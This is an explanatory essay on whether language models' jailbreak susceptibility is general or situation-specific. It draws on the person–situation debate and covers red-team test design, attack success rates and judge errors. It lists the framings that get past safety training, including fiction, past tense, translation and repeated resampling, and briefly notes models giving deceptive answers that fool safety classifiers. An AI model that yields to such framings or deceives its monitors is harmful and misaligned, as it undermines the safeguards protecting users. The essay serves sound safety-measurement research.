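# Is jailbreak susceptibility a general trait of a language model or specific to the situation?

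## Jailbreaks and the debate over traits and situations

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for a weapon design or a fraud scheme. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request that this safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks work on some models and fail on others, which raises the practical question of whether a model that can be talked into one kind of harmful answer is also more likely to fail on other subjects and with other wordings.

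As a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a model to keep secrets that would spoil somebody's fun, such as the murderer in a detective novel, the score of a recorded football match that the user has not yet watched, or the contents of a birthday present. If a user asks outright who the murderer is, the model refuses. But the user could seek the same secret by asking for a comic sketch in which two readers argue over the last chapter, asking in Portuguese, putting the question in the past tense, or handing the novel to a summarising tool and requesting only the ending.

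In real testing, a harmful request's harm domain is its subject (weapons, fraud, hacking), and its framing is how the user puts it (directly, as fiction, in the past tense, in another language, through a tool). A cell is one harm domain combined with one framing. The spoiler model has three subjects and five framings, which make fifteen cells, such as football scores requested in Portuguese.

Testers measure a model's weakness in a cell by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an unsafe response. If ten of forty attempts to get the murderer's name through a comic sketch succeed, the rate in that cell is 25 percent. A person, a fixed rule or another model judges which responses are unsafe, and the judge's mistakes affect the rate along with the tested model's.

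If susceptibility to jailbreaks is a general trait, a model that is weaker than other models in one situation will be weaker in all of them. Testing how well it conceals the murderer in a detective novel would then show roughly how well it keeps a birthday present secret. If susceptibility is specific to the situation, a model that reveals the murderer when asked in Portuguese may still be the best at withholding football scores, and only testing would show this. The difference matters to red teams, the groups that attack a model on purpose to find its failures before others do, because their time is limited. They could test a few situations and infer the rest if susceptibility were a general trait, but would otherwise have to test every situation they care about. Susceptibility can also be a mixture of the two, and the most interesting question is how to measure that mixture.

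Psychologists have already had this argument, about people.

### The person–situation debate

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in a variety of settings. Conduct in one setting turned out to be a poor guide to conduct in another. If honesty were a general trait, a child who copied answers in an arithmetic test would also be one of the likelier children to cheat at a game. Walter Mischel, the psychologist at the centre of the later debate, traces a research programme back to these studies. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes its assumption that people keep a stable rank order across situations, so that the most conscientious person in one situation should also be the most conscientious in others. Researchers measured this with the cross-situational consistency coefficient, the correlation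 across a group of people between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that knowing one number doesn't help in guessing the other.

In a study published in 1929, Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table. The average correlation across situations was about .14. Mischel reports that the result shocked Newcomb, who eventually changed careers and became a social psychologist. Studies over the following decades found similarly low correlations.

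Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* turned the accumulated evidence into a crisis for personality psychology. Its claim is usually presented as an upper limit on correlations. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from David Funder's personality textbook, published by W. W. Norton, gives the limit as seldom more than .30, or at most .40, for correlations between personality and behaviour or between behaviour in one situation and in another. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes the original passage, in which Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for correlations between .20 and .30 that relate a trait inferred from a questionnaire to behaviour measured in some other way. Richard Nisbett introduced the .40 figure in 1980. The limit is therefore applied to two different quantities, and the relevant one for jailbreaks is the correlation between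 failures in one situation and failures in another.

This led to situationism, the view that the situation drives behaviour and personality matters little. Its best-known evidence came from experiments in which a small change in circumstances had a large effect on behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes several. In one, 88 percent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 percent of people who had found nothing (later studies had trouble replicating this result). In another, 70 percent of participants who were alone went to help a woman they heard fall and scream in the next room, compared with 7 percent of those sitting beside a stranger who took no notice.

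These striking numbers are averages, and they don't show whether people's rank order in helpfulness would stay the same with or without a dime, because each participant met only one condition. Mischel himself rejected the strong reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained in 1973 that the book "has been widely misunderstood to imply that people show no consistencies."

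Funder and Daniel Ozer gave the reply that did most to calm the argument. In 1983 they asked how large the effects of situations are, if a correlation of .40 is too small to take traits seriously. They converted the results of classic social psychology experiments to correlations, ignoring the direction of each effect. The payment people received for saying something they did not believe correlated with their change of attitude at .36. Failing to help correlated with being in a hurry at .39 and with the number of bystanders at .38. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an authority figure told participants to give electric shocks to a stranger, obedience correlated with the isolation of the victim at .42 and with the closeness of the authority figure at .36. These studies presumably became famous partly because their effects were large. The W. W. Norton chapter adds a wide-ranging review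 from 2003 that put the typical situational effect in social psychology at .21.

Situations, then, did not affect behaviour more than personal traits did. The same chapter also shows how often predictions based on the disputed correlation would be correct. Under a simple model in which guessing is right half the time, a correlation of .40 gives correct predictions 70 percent of the time (half, plus half the correlation). That is useful to an employer choosing whom to send on an expensive course. A red team that used such a correlation to decide which cells to skip would be wrong about 30 percent of the time, which seems too often when the tests concern weapons. The Funder and Ozer result settles the dispute over the relative importance of persons and situations, but it doesn't establish how accurate predictions must be for a given purpose.

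The chapter also distinguishes two kinds of consistency that the debate had often confused. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but whoever talks more than the other guests is likely to talk more than the others in the queue too. Funder calls this relative consistency, in which people keep their ranking even though their behaviour changes, and a trait requires only relative consistency, not absolute consistency.

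### Averages and single acts

In 1979, Seymour Epstein asked how much a single act should be expected to show. A child who cheats on one arithmetic test may have slept badly or sat next to someone easy to copy from. Such accidents cancel out over many observations. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, a paper on how consistent behaviour is over time and across situations, reports Epstein's finding that, for several kinds of response, averages become more reliable as they include more occasions. The paper also notes that consistency between two situations may appear only after several observations in each.

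The arithmetic behind this is older than the debate. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, date it to the turn of the twentieth century, when the Spearman–Brown formula already predicted what averaging would do. Suppose that a person's score in any situation is the sum of a part that the person carries everywhere and a part peculiar to that situation, and scale the scores so that their variance across people is 1. If scores in any two situations correlate at r, the part carried everywhere has variance r and the peculiar part has variance 1 − r. Now average the person's scores over k situations. The part carried everywhere stays as it was. The peculiar parts partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the part carried everywhere:

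reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If behavior in any two situations correlates at .30 across people, an average over ten situations has a reliability of 10(.3)/(1 + 9(.3)) = 3/3.7 = .81. This means that an average over another ten situations of the same sort would correlate with the first at .81. The weak consistency between single situations, which seemed to discredit personality psychology, is therefore enough to yield a respectable measure when behavior is averaged over enough situations.

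Averaging over situations helps much less in predicting a single new act. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a k-situation average and behaviour in one new situation is r divided by the square root of r + (1 − r)/k. For r = .30 and ten situations, that gives .49. Adding more situations hardly helps, because even an average over infinitely many would correlate with one new act at only the square root of .30, or .55, leaving 70 percent of the variance in that act unexplained.

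| Correlation between single situations | Reliability of a 5-situation average | Of a 10-situation average | Of a 20-situation average | 10-situation average against one new situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .14 | .45 | .62 | .77 | .29 |
| .30 | .68 | .81 | .90 | .49 |
| .50 | .83 | .91 | .95 | .67 |

The row for .14 roughly matches Newcomb's case. The formula gives an average over all 21 camp situations a reliability of about .77, so the boys probably did differ in overall extraversion. Newcomb's data were therefore compatible with a trait, but also with that trait being nearly useless for predicting how much a boy would talk at the next meal. A trait can predict averages well and single acts badly, and in much of the debate one side cited the averages while the other cited the acts.

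The same caution applies to jailbreak leaderboards. A model's average attack success rate over many cells may be highly repeatable, and the resulting ranking of models may hold on a new set of cells, even while failures in any particular cell remain hard to predict. A highly reliable overall safety score is therefore weak evidence that susceptibility is general enough for a red team to predict specific failures.

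The formula assumes that all pairs of situations correlate about equally. If ten framings of the detective-novel question correlate with one another at .60 but with the birthday-present question at only .10, their average will be very reliable, but nearly all of that reliability will concern detective novels. Averaging over repetitions of the same situation removes only noise, whereas averaging over different situations also removes real differences between them. If two situations correlate at .30 but each measurement has a reliability of only .50, the standard correction (divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities) puts the underlying correlation at .60. Low correlations between single acts can come from noise, true specificity or both, and only repeated observation within each situation can separate the two.

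### Patterns that averaging removes

Mischel never disputed that averages are reliable, but he and Yuichi Shoda objected that averaging discards the interesting variation between situations. They drew a comparison with meteorology. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who looked only at such trends would learn little about what makes the weather change. Averaging is the right treatment if a person's variation across situations is noise, but if that variation forms a repeating pattern, the pattern belongs to the person as much as the average does.

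At a six-week residential summer camp, observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded behaviours such as verbal aggression, compliance and whining in five situations: a peer teased or provoked the child, a peer made a friendly approach, an adult gave praise, an adult gave a warning, or an adult imposed a time out. The researchers expressed each child's behaviour in standard deviations above or below the camp average for that situation, which removed the situation's general effect on the children. This gave each child a profile of if–then relations. For example, if an adult warns a particular child, the child's verbal aggression is well above the norm, and if a peer approaches, it is a little below.

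If behavior reflected only a trait and random error, such a profile from one half of the observations should on average correlate at zero with the profile from the other half. The average correlations were .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk, all statistically significant. Across only the three unpleasant situations (teasing, warning, time out), the average was .48 for verbal aggression and .45 for compliance, but it dropped to .08 for whining. Individual children varied widely. One child's verbal-aggression profiles correlated at .89 between the two halves, and another's at .49.

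A reanalysis of older data hints at what people may mean when they call themselves consistent. In a study of 63 students at Carleton College, those who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than those who saw themselves as variable. But their if–then profiles had an average stability near .5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability.

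Funder accepts that these patterns exist but doubts that they are large. A profile is what remains after the overall average is subtracted, and such remainders are hard to measure well. Funder cites a 2008 study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff in which general dispositions had stabilities of around .80 and the if–then signatures around .30. Funder also asks whether the patterns predict anything that people care about, as broad traits do. The camp data support Mischel and Shoda's narrower claim that the patterns are not pure noise. They don't establish that a profile is the better basis for prediction, and stabilities of .19 and .28 suggest that for some behaviours it would be a poor one.

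One could respond to stable patterns by defining traits more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Doris distinguishes stability, the same conduct over repeated trials of similar conditions, from consistency, the same conduct across widely different conditions. Doris thinks most people lack consistent traits but have local ones, such as honesty in one type of setting. Funder illustrates the problem with narrowing traits through the example of Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home, and then turns out to be dominant at home about money but not about dinner. Each split improves prediction but explains less, until the only explanation for why Mary dominates meetings is that she tends to dominate meetings. Similarly, one could attribute a language model's failures on past-tense requests about fraud to a weakness for past-tense requests about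 fraud. This would record a known fault but give no basis for predicting how the model handles other combinations of topic and phrasing.

In 2001, William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as the whole frequency distribution of a person's momentary states, which preserves broad traits without requiring consistent behavior. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* describes the later version of the idea, Whole Trait Theory, in similar terms. A sociable person has sociable moments more often than other people but also has plenty of unsociable ones, so a proper description includes the distribution's average, spread and skew. Low correlations between single acts are unsurprising on this view, because each act is one draw from a wide distribution, but the averages can still be stable. The idea suits language models rather well, because their output usually involves literal random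 draws. Two models might both fail on 20 percent of attempts, one because it always fails on the same fifth of the prompts and never on the others, and the other because it has a one-in-five chance of failing on every prompt. Someone trying to repair them would need to know how each model's failures are distributed as well as the average rate.

### Three kinds of consistency

The person–situation debate conflated three questions that have separate answers, and the same questions arise for models. Do average failure rates change with the situation? Do models rank in the same order across situations? Does each model show the same pattern of failures across situations when retested?

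Invented numbers show how the answers can come apart. Suppose testers try three models under three framings, in two rounds with fresh prompts, and find these attack success rates (first round, then second):

| Model | Direct request | Fiction | Another language | Average, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 4% | 40%, 42% | 10%, 11% | 18.3% |
| B | 5%, 6% | 10%, 9% | 40%, 41% | 18.3% |
| C | 2%, 2% | 25%, 24% | 28%, 27% | 18.3% |
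| All three, first round | 4% | 25% | 26% | |

Average jailbreak rates depend on the framing. Direct requests succeed 4 percent of the time, while requests framed as fiction or written in another language succeed about six times as often. The ranking of the models also changes with the framing, since A is the weakest under fiction and B is the weakest in another language. But each model's pattern across framings stays similar from one round to the next. In the first round, A's rate is 15 points above the average for fiction and 16 below the average for other languages, and in the second it is 17 above and 15 below. A leaderboard based on overall averages would show the three models as equally safe, which would mislead a user writing fiction.

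Other results are equally possible. If A had failed more often than B, and B more often than C, in every column, the ranking would have held even though the averages moved, just as talkative people talk more than others both at the party and in the queue. If the second round had shown a different pattern from the first, with A now failing mainly in another language, there would be no stable profiles to learn, and the differences would come from noise or from a change somebody had made to the model between rounds.

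Questions about average rates, ranking and profiles each need their own evidence. The experiments with dimes and bystanders concern average rates. The studies by Hartshorne and May and by Newcomb concern ranking, as does the .30 ceiling when it refers to the correlation between behaviour in two situations. The camp study concerns profiles. Much of the dispute arose because people used evidence on one of these questions to answer another, and reports on model safety can lead to the same mistake. A finding that translation raises attack success rates for every model shows that the situation matters on average, but not whether a model's failures in one situation predict its failures in another. Splitting the variance in failure rates into parts for model, harm domain and framing measures how much each contributes.

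The answer also affects how models should be tested. If average failure rates change across situations but the ranking of models holds, a buyer can use a small test to find the safest of several models, though even that model may still fail four times in ten under a hard framing. If the ranking changes but each model keeps its own vulnerability profile, the pattern of its failure rates across prompts, testers have to test each situation separately, but their findings hold until someone changes the model. Researchers have begun to measure these profiles alongside average failure rates.

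### How far the comparison with people goes

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) apply Funder's three-part scheme of persons, situations and behaviours to a language model, looking for the "person" inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They wrote pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of a high level of a personality trait and one of a low level. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that were active for one reaction but not the other. Turning such a feature up or down moved the model's choices in both directions across a separate and varied set of situations. The features still distinguished high from low reactions after rewording, though unevenly. For conscientiousness, the difference between how many high and low reactions activated the feature rose from 316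 to 329 out of 500, while for neuroticism it fell from 274 to 151.

That makes it plausible that a single internal quantity can influence a model's behaviour in many situations, which is part of what a general susceptibility to jailbreaks would require. But the study did not examine refusals, and because it covered only one model, it cannot address differences between models, which are what "trait" refers to in the person–situation debate. Zhang and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Han and colleagues in which assigning a persona to a model changed its self-reports, but its behaviour in concrete situations matched them only weakly, a problem much like the one Mischel saw in questionnaires.

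The comparison with human studies is imperfect in several ways, some of which favor people who study models. Five hundred copies of a model count as one subject, unlike five hundred children in a psychology study. Models that share weights or training data aren't fully independent either, and it isn't obvious what population a sample of models represents. Studies often include so few distinct models that correlations across them are very imprecise. With ten unrelated models, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.41 to .78, which covers both of the rival predictions.

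A second difference is that models can be retrained quickly. Adult personality changes slowly, so a test score from last year is still informative. A developer can learn of a jailbreak and train against it within days, fixing that weakness but leaving similar ones in place. A model's profile may therefore partly reflect which attacks its developer knew about. The weights of a frozen copy do not change, so any change in its behaviour must come from random sampling or the software around it.

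Repeated sampling gives testers of models an advantage over researchers who study children. A child who meets the same insult a hundred times will remember the earlier ones, but a model won't if each attempt starts a fresh conversation. Testers can therefore reduce the noise within a cell as far as their budget allows. If failure rates in two well-sampled cells still don't correlate across models, Epstein's defence that single acts are merely unreliable can't explain the low correlation, which must come from the cells themselves.

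It is less clear that harm domains and framings are the right way to divide up situations. Mischel and Shoda warn that if researchers define situations by features that matter to them but mean little to the people under study, the resulting profiles will look unstable and meaningless. They therefore used situations such as "a peer teases the child" rather than "the child is in the woodworking shop." The children and staff at the camp could describe in their own words when somebody would lose their temper. Testers find categories such as fraud and fiction natural, but a model's failures may depend on features that occur across these categories, perhaps the length of a prompt or the presence of a rare word.

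The most important difference for safety is who picks the situation. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, a person's average behavior is useful to know when judging a future roommate or employee, because it describes how they will generally act in ordinary life. A model's ordinary users present a roughly similar range of situations, but an attacker will try one situation after another and stay with whichever works, regardless of how well the model behaves in the others.

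## Collecting model responses that can answer the question

Suppose forty developers each train a model to keep secrets like those above, and testers want to know whether a model that gives away one kind will give away the others. To save time, they ask about detective novels only through comic sketches, about football scores only in Portuguese, and about birthday presents only in the past tense. They find that the models that reveal murderers' names are no more likely than the others to reveal scores. Susceptibility might depend on the subject, or it might depend on the framing. If it depends on the framing, a model that withholds scores in Portuguese would also withhold murderers' names in Portuguese. The testers can't tell which explanation is right, because they used a different framing for each subject, and collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help.

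A crossed design solves this by testing every harm domain under every framing. Some pairs of tests then share a domain, some share a framing and some share neither, so testers can compare how strongly failures correlate across models for each kind of pair. If failures on football scores in Portuguese correlate at .60 with failures on football scores in the past tense, but only at .20 with failures on murderers in Portuguese, weaknesses depend more on the domain than on the framing.

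The same underlying requests should appear under every framing. Otherwise one framing may look dangerous only because it got milder requests, which models answer more readily. Each cell also needs several prompts, because with only one, researchers couldn't tell whether a model is weak in that cell or just weak against that prompt's wording. Forty models, five domains, five framings, ten prompts per cell and ten responses per prompt come to 100,000 responses, which is modest by current standards. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million by putting 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each.

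Many studies instead combine existing benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule). In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) combined eight, each with its own prompts and judge. Only two of the eight used a judge that matches strings of text, and those two formed a separate dimension, which they interpret as contextual harm. Either the shared content or the shared scoring method may explain this grouping. Scoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would help to tell which.

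Partly crossed datasets exist. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, put the same 520 harmful requests to seven models while switching a cautionary instruction, an answer template and the attack itself on and off. Even small changes shifted attack success rates, which the content of the requests can't explain because it stayed the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed six models with four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model that organises its work), producing 60,112 observations.

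Six models give even less precise correlations than the ten considered earlier. With six, an observed correlation of .30 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from −.68 to .89, compared with −.01 to .56 for forty models and .11 to .47 for a hundred. Extra prompts make the estimates of each model's failure rates more precise, but they don't increase the number of models.

The analysis also has to account for the crossed design. Six domains under six framings make 36 cells but only six framings, so a model's weakness to fictional framing will appear in six of the cells. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a design that crossed six conditions with six others, in which treating the 36 combinations as unrelated inflated a reliability coefficient from .257 to .629.

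### Repeated responses

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models at four temperatures, with five seeds each. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts got different labels in different runs. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5 to 12 percent of the prompts got different labels, probably because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and because the judge labelled inconsistently.

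Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. This was true of 89 percent of the copyright prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Such instability adds noise when there are few responses per prompt, and noise lowers correlations. Failures on a subject like copyright could therefore correlate weakly with failures on other subjects even if one trait caused them all.

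Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to test how much the number of responses per prompt matters. They generated responses from artificial models that differed along a single factor, then measured how much of the variance the largest component explained. It explained 24 percent with one response per prompt, 73 percent with ten, and over 85 percent with thirty. A researcher who collected only one response per prompt might conclude that susceptibility is mostly specific to the situation, although the simulation included no situation-specific differences.

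The Spearman–Brown formula gives almost the same numbers. If single responses correlate at r = .24, averages of ten should correlate at 10(.24)/(1 + 9(.24)) = .76, and averages of thirty at .90. Here k, the number of responses averaged, counts repeats of the same prompt, not different situations.

Repeats compete with new prompts for the same budget. Suppose that a model's chance of failure varies between the prompts in a cell with variance A, and that the randomness of a single response adds variance B. The average over P prompts with S responses each then has an error variance of

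A/P + B/(PS)

With 100 responses per cell, going from ten prompts with ten responses each to a hundred prompts with one response each cuts the first term to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged. New prompts are therefore better than repeats for estimating a cell's average rate, but only repeats can show how a model's failures are distributed over the prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per prompt, at temperature zero. One response is tolerable when scores average hundreds of prompts, but it makes conclusions about individual prompts risky.

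Larsen judged sample sizes by how often a smaller sample had the same majority label as all twenty responses. For one model, a single response matched 92.5 percent of the time, and ten responses matched 97.8 percent of the time. Matching the majority label is a lenient test, though. If a harmful request succeeds six times in twenty, the majority label is still "refuse", even though a red team would want to know about the six successes.

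Tests in which one model probes another over several turns are noisier still. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran such audits ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. For models with their safety training intact, the typical distance between a score and the ten-run average fell from 8.3 points out of 100 with one run to 0.9 with nine. The nine runs were among the ten used for the average, which makes the 0.9 artificially low, but 8.3 points is enough to change the order of many models.

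Each response should also have its own random seed. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) asked individual models the same sets of questions up to a hundred times each. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, not safety. When every answer had its own seed, Ali found no groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together. Such groups appeared when all the questions in a round shared a seed, because the same random numbers favoured the same answer letter across the round. Sharing a set of worked examples within a round also created groups. A jailbreak study that reuses one seed for a whole round of prompts therefore risks finding a factor that comes from the shared seed rather than from the model.

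### Comparing the same kind of rate

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts count as one trial. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that together are enough to make comparing such rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. The second is measurement validity, meaning that the observed rates measure those quantities accurately.

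Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of an invalid comparison from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of .89 for a repeated-sampling attack and .31 for an attack that adds an optimised string to the request. The first attack generated 392 responses per request and counted the one that a scoring model ranked as most harmful, while the second generated only one response. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − .99³⁹² = .98. The gap between .89 and .31 is therefore weak evidence of which attack is better. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues resampled plainly worded requests fifty times at a high temperature and got a success rate of .83 against a model that others had considered among the safest.

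The same mistake can create or hide a trait. The two models described earlier both fail on 20 percent of attempts, one always on the same fifth of the prompts and the other at random on all of them. With one response per prompt, they tie. If testers instead count a prompt as a failure when the model fails on any of ten attempts, the first model still scores 20 percent and the second scores 1 − .8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If testers used single attempts for direct requests and the ten-attempt rule for fiction, the models' ranking would appear to depend on the framing when only the counting rule had changed. Either rule is defensible (attackers do retry), as long as it is the same in every cell.

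### What a judge's mistakes do to correlations

Random mistakes by the judge add noise, which makes failures look more specific to the situation than they are. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that a judge that samples its verdicts at random can label the same response harmful once and harmless the next time. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, jailbreak success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's temperature at zero, the rates didn't fall at all. A low temperature makes a judge's verdicts consistent, but they can still be wrong.

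Mistakes that follow a particular model from cell to cell have the opposite effect. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of .50 and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet the measured rates are .46 and .60. This happens if the judge catches 76 percent of the first model's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16 percent of its safe ones, while the figures for the second model are 90 and 30 percent.

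A judge that over-flags one model's writing style will probably do so in every cell, making that model look generally susceptible. Suppose that true failure rates in two cells are uncorrelated across models and have a standard deviation of 10 points in each cell. If the judge's bias about each model shifts both cells by the same amount, and this bias has a standard deviation of 7 points across models, the measured rates will correlate at 49/(100 + 49) = .33, which is about as much consistency as Mischel's critics and defenders argued over. Using a different judge for each domain would weaken real correlations, because each judge adds its own bias.

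Judges vary this much in practice. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 596 responses. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three chat models used as judges caught between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful responses. In Gautam and colleagues' audits, the smallest judge gave a pass or a low severity rating to 44 percent of the cases that a much stronger judge rated severe.

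The judge's errors also depend on which model wrote the responses. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared two judges' labels with human labels on responses from five models. One judge's agreement with the human labels was especially low for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. For the same two models, two newer judges gave success rates about 30 percent apart. Larsen found that even when a model gave five identical responses to a prompt, the judge sometimes labeled them differently. This happened for 9 of 154 such prompts with one model and 1 of 643 with another.

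*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that counting a jailbreak as successful if any of many attempts succeeds makes false alarms more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of safe responses has a 64 percent chance of flagging at least one of fifty safe responses, if its errors are independent. The same paper cites evidence that some models give deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers, which could raise a model's measured failure rate under every framing.

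The remedy is to check the judge against people separately for each model and framing, but few studies have the resources to do this well. In the language study by Zhang and colleagues, two evaluators labelled 300 responses and agreed with the judge on 93 and 97 percent of them. This check is better than most, but it covers only thirty responses per language. In Bengali, agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect) was .61 for one evaluator and .84 for the other. Uncorrected agreement can also overstate how accurate a judge is. If only 5 percent of responses are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with people 95 percent of the time.

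### Which models and prompts carry information

The 61 configurations in that study are sixteen models, each run at up to four sampling settings. Estimated safety ability (a position on a scale of safe responding) differed by an average of .044 between two settings of one model, compared with .465 between different models with similar overall failure rates. Counting each setting as a separate respondent is therefore close to counting the same respondent several times. If an analyst treated all 61 configurations as independent, an observed correlation of .30 would have a confidence interval of .05 to .51, which excludes zero. With sixteen respondents, the interval would be −.23 to .69, which includes it. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same ranking when they repeated their analysis with one setting per model, so the extra settings did little to distort the estimates, but the results still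 come from sixteen models made by five companies.

Different models from one developer pose a milder version of the problem. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models. Of the 93 models with relatives in the sample, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Ali shows how relatives can distort a factor analysis. Across 24 models answering 500 multiple-choice questions, a faint sign of an extra factor disappeared whenever Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, but remained when Ali removed five other models at random. A much larger apparent factor depended on one small model that answered "A" 81 percent of the time. Leaving out one model or one family at a time is an easy way to catch both problems.

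Prompts can be redundant too, if nearly all models pass them or nearly all fail them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports substantial ceiling effects in safety benchmarks, meaning many models score close to the maximum. A prompt on which all the models do the same thing can't be used to distinguish them, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such prompts before their analysis.

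Prompts that almost every model refuses are a bigger problem, because they limit how large a correlation can be. Suppose that 2 percent of models fail one prompt and 50 percent fail another, and that every model that fails the first also fails the second. Failures at those two rates can't overlap more than this, yet the correlation is only .14. A domain in which almost all models refuse will therefore seem unrelated to the others even if it is related. Testers can look for harder prompts in that domain, or use statistical models that account for prompt difficulty.

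Some prompts in these collections aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts and found that one of the requests for adult content was for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered one of the ten prompts in the political category a clear violation of the policy in question, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Zhang and colleagues had a model rate their 315 prompts, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. A model that answers such prompts is being helpful. If these prompts are concentrated in one domain, models' scores in that domain will partly reflect helpfulness, and a low correlation with scores in other domains will be little evidence about jailbreaks.

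### Refusals that come from confusion

A model can also score as safe because it didn't understand the question. A weak model asked in Javanese for the murderer's name may apologize or give a muddled answer, and a judge that checks only for the name will count that response as safe. Capable models understand the request, so their scores depend on whether they refuse it. The weakest models may therefore look safest in difficult languages and encodings, which would change the models' ranking between framings for a reason unrelated to their safety training.

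The language study checked whether incomprehension explained why xAI's Grok models failed more often in English than in less common languages such as Bengali. Another model classified each safe response as either genuine or a sign of incomprehension. Only 2.2 percent showed incomprehension, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point, so it doesn't explain the pattern. Translators can cause a similar error. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a model's response doesn't show whether it would help someone hot-wire a car.

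High temperatures may also produce nonsense that is mistaken for caution. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0 percent, at the highest temperature and suggests incoherent output may be the reason. Researchers can check this directly by making a harmless request in the same framing, such as asking for a summary of the novel's first chapter in Javanese. If the model can't do that, its refusal to name the murderer should count as missing data. The check won't identify a model that refuses because it detects a test.

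### Checks for somebody else's dataset

- Make a table of harm domains against framings. If each domain appears under only one framing, no analysis can separate them.
- Count the models again after merging sampling settings, renamed copies and close relatives. With fewer than about thirty left, expect very wide intervals around any correlation.
- Find out how many responses lie behind each number, whether each had its own seed, and whether the number is an average or the best of several attempts. The rule should be the same in every cell.
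- Look for the judge's error rates by model and by framing. A single figure for overall accuracy is not enough.
- Check how many models fail each prompt. Where nearly all of them pass, low correlations mean little.
- Read some of the prompts and some of the refusals, in the language and form that the models saw.

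## Separating the effects of model, harm domain and framing

Once testers have a failure rate for every model in every cell, they can work out how much of the variation comes from the models, how much from the domains and framings, and how much from particular combinations. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out a method for this, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. It separates the object of measurement, which the scores are supposed to tell apart, from the facets, which are testing conditions that could reasonably have been different. For jailbreaks, the objects are the models, and the facets are harm domain and framing. A model's score in a cell is then a sum:

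score = overall average + model + domain + framing + (model × domain) + (model × framing) + (domain × framing) + remainder

The model, domain and framing terms are main effects. The terms in brackets are interactions, which are the effects of a particular combination beyond the separate effects of its two parts. The remainder combines random noise with anything specific to one model in one combination of domain and framing. Each term's variance measures how much it contributes to the differences between scores.

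### Main effects and interactions

Suppose that model A gives away the murderer's name in 10 percent of direct requests and model B in 20 percent. If comic sketches raise the rates to 30 and 40 percent, the framing has a main effect of 20 points and A is still the safer model. If they raise A's rate to 50 percent and B's to 30, B is the safer model for comic sketches.

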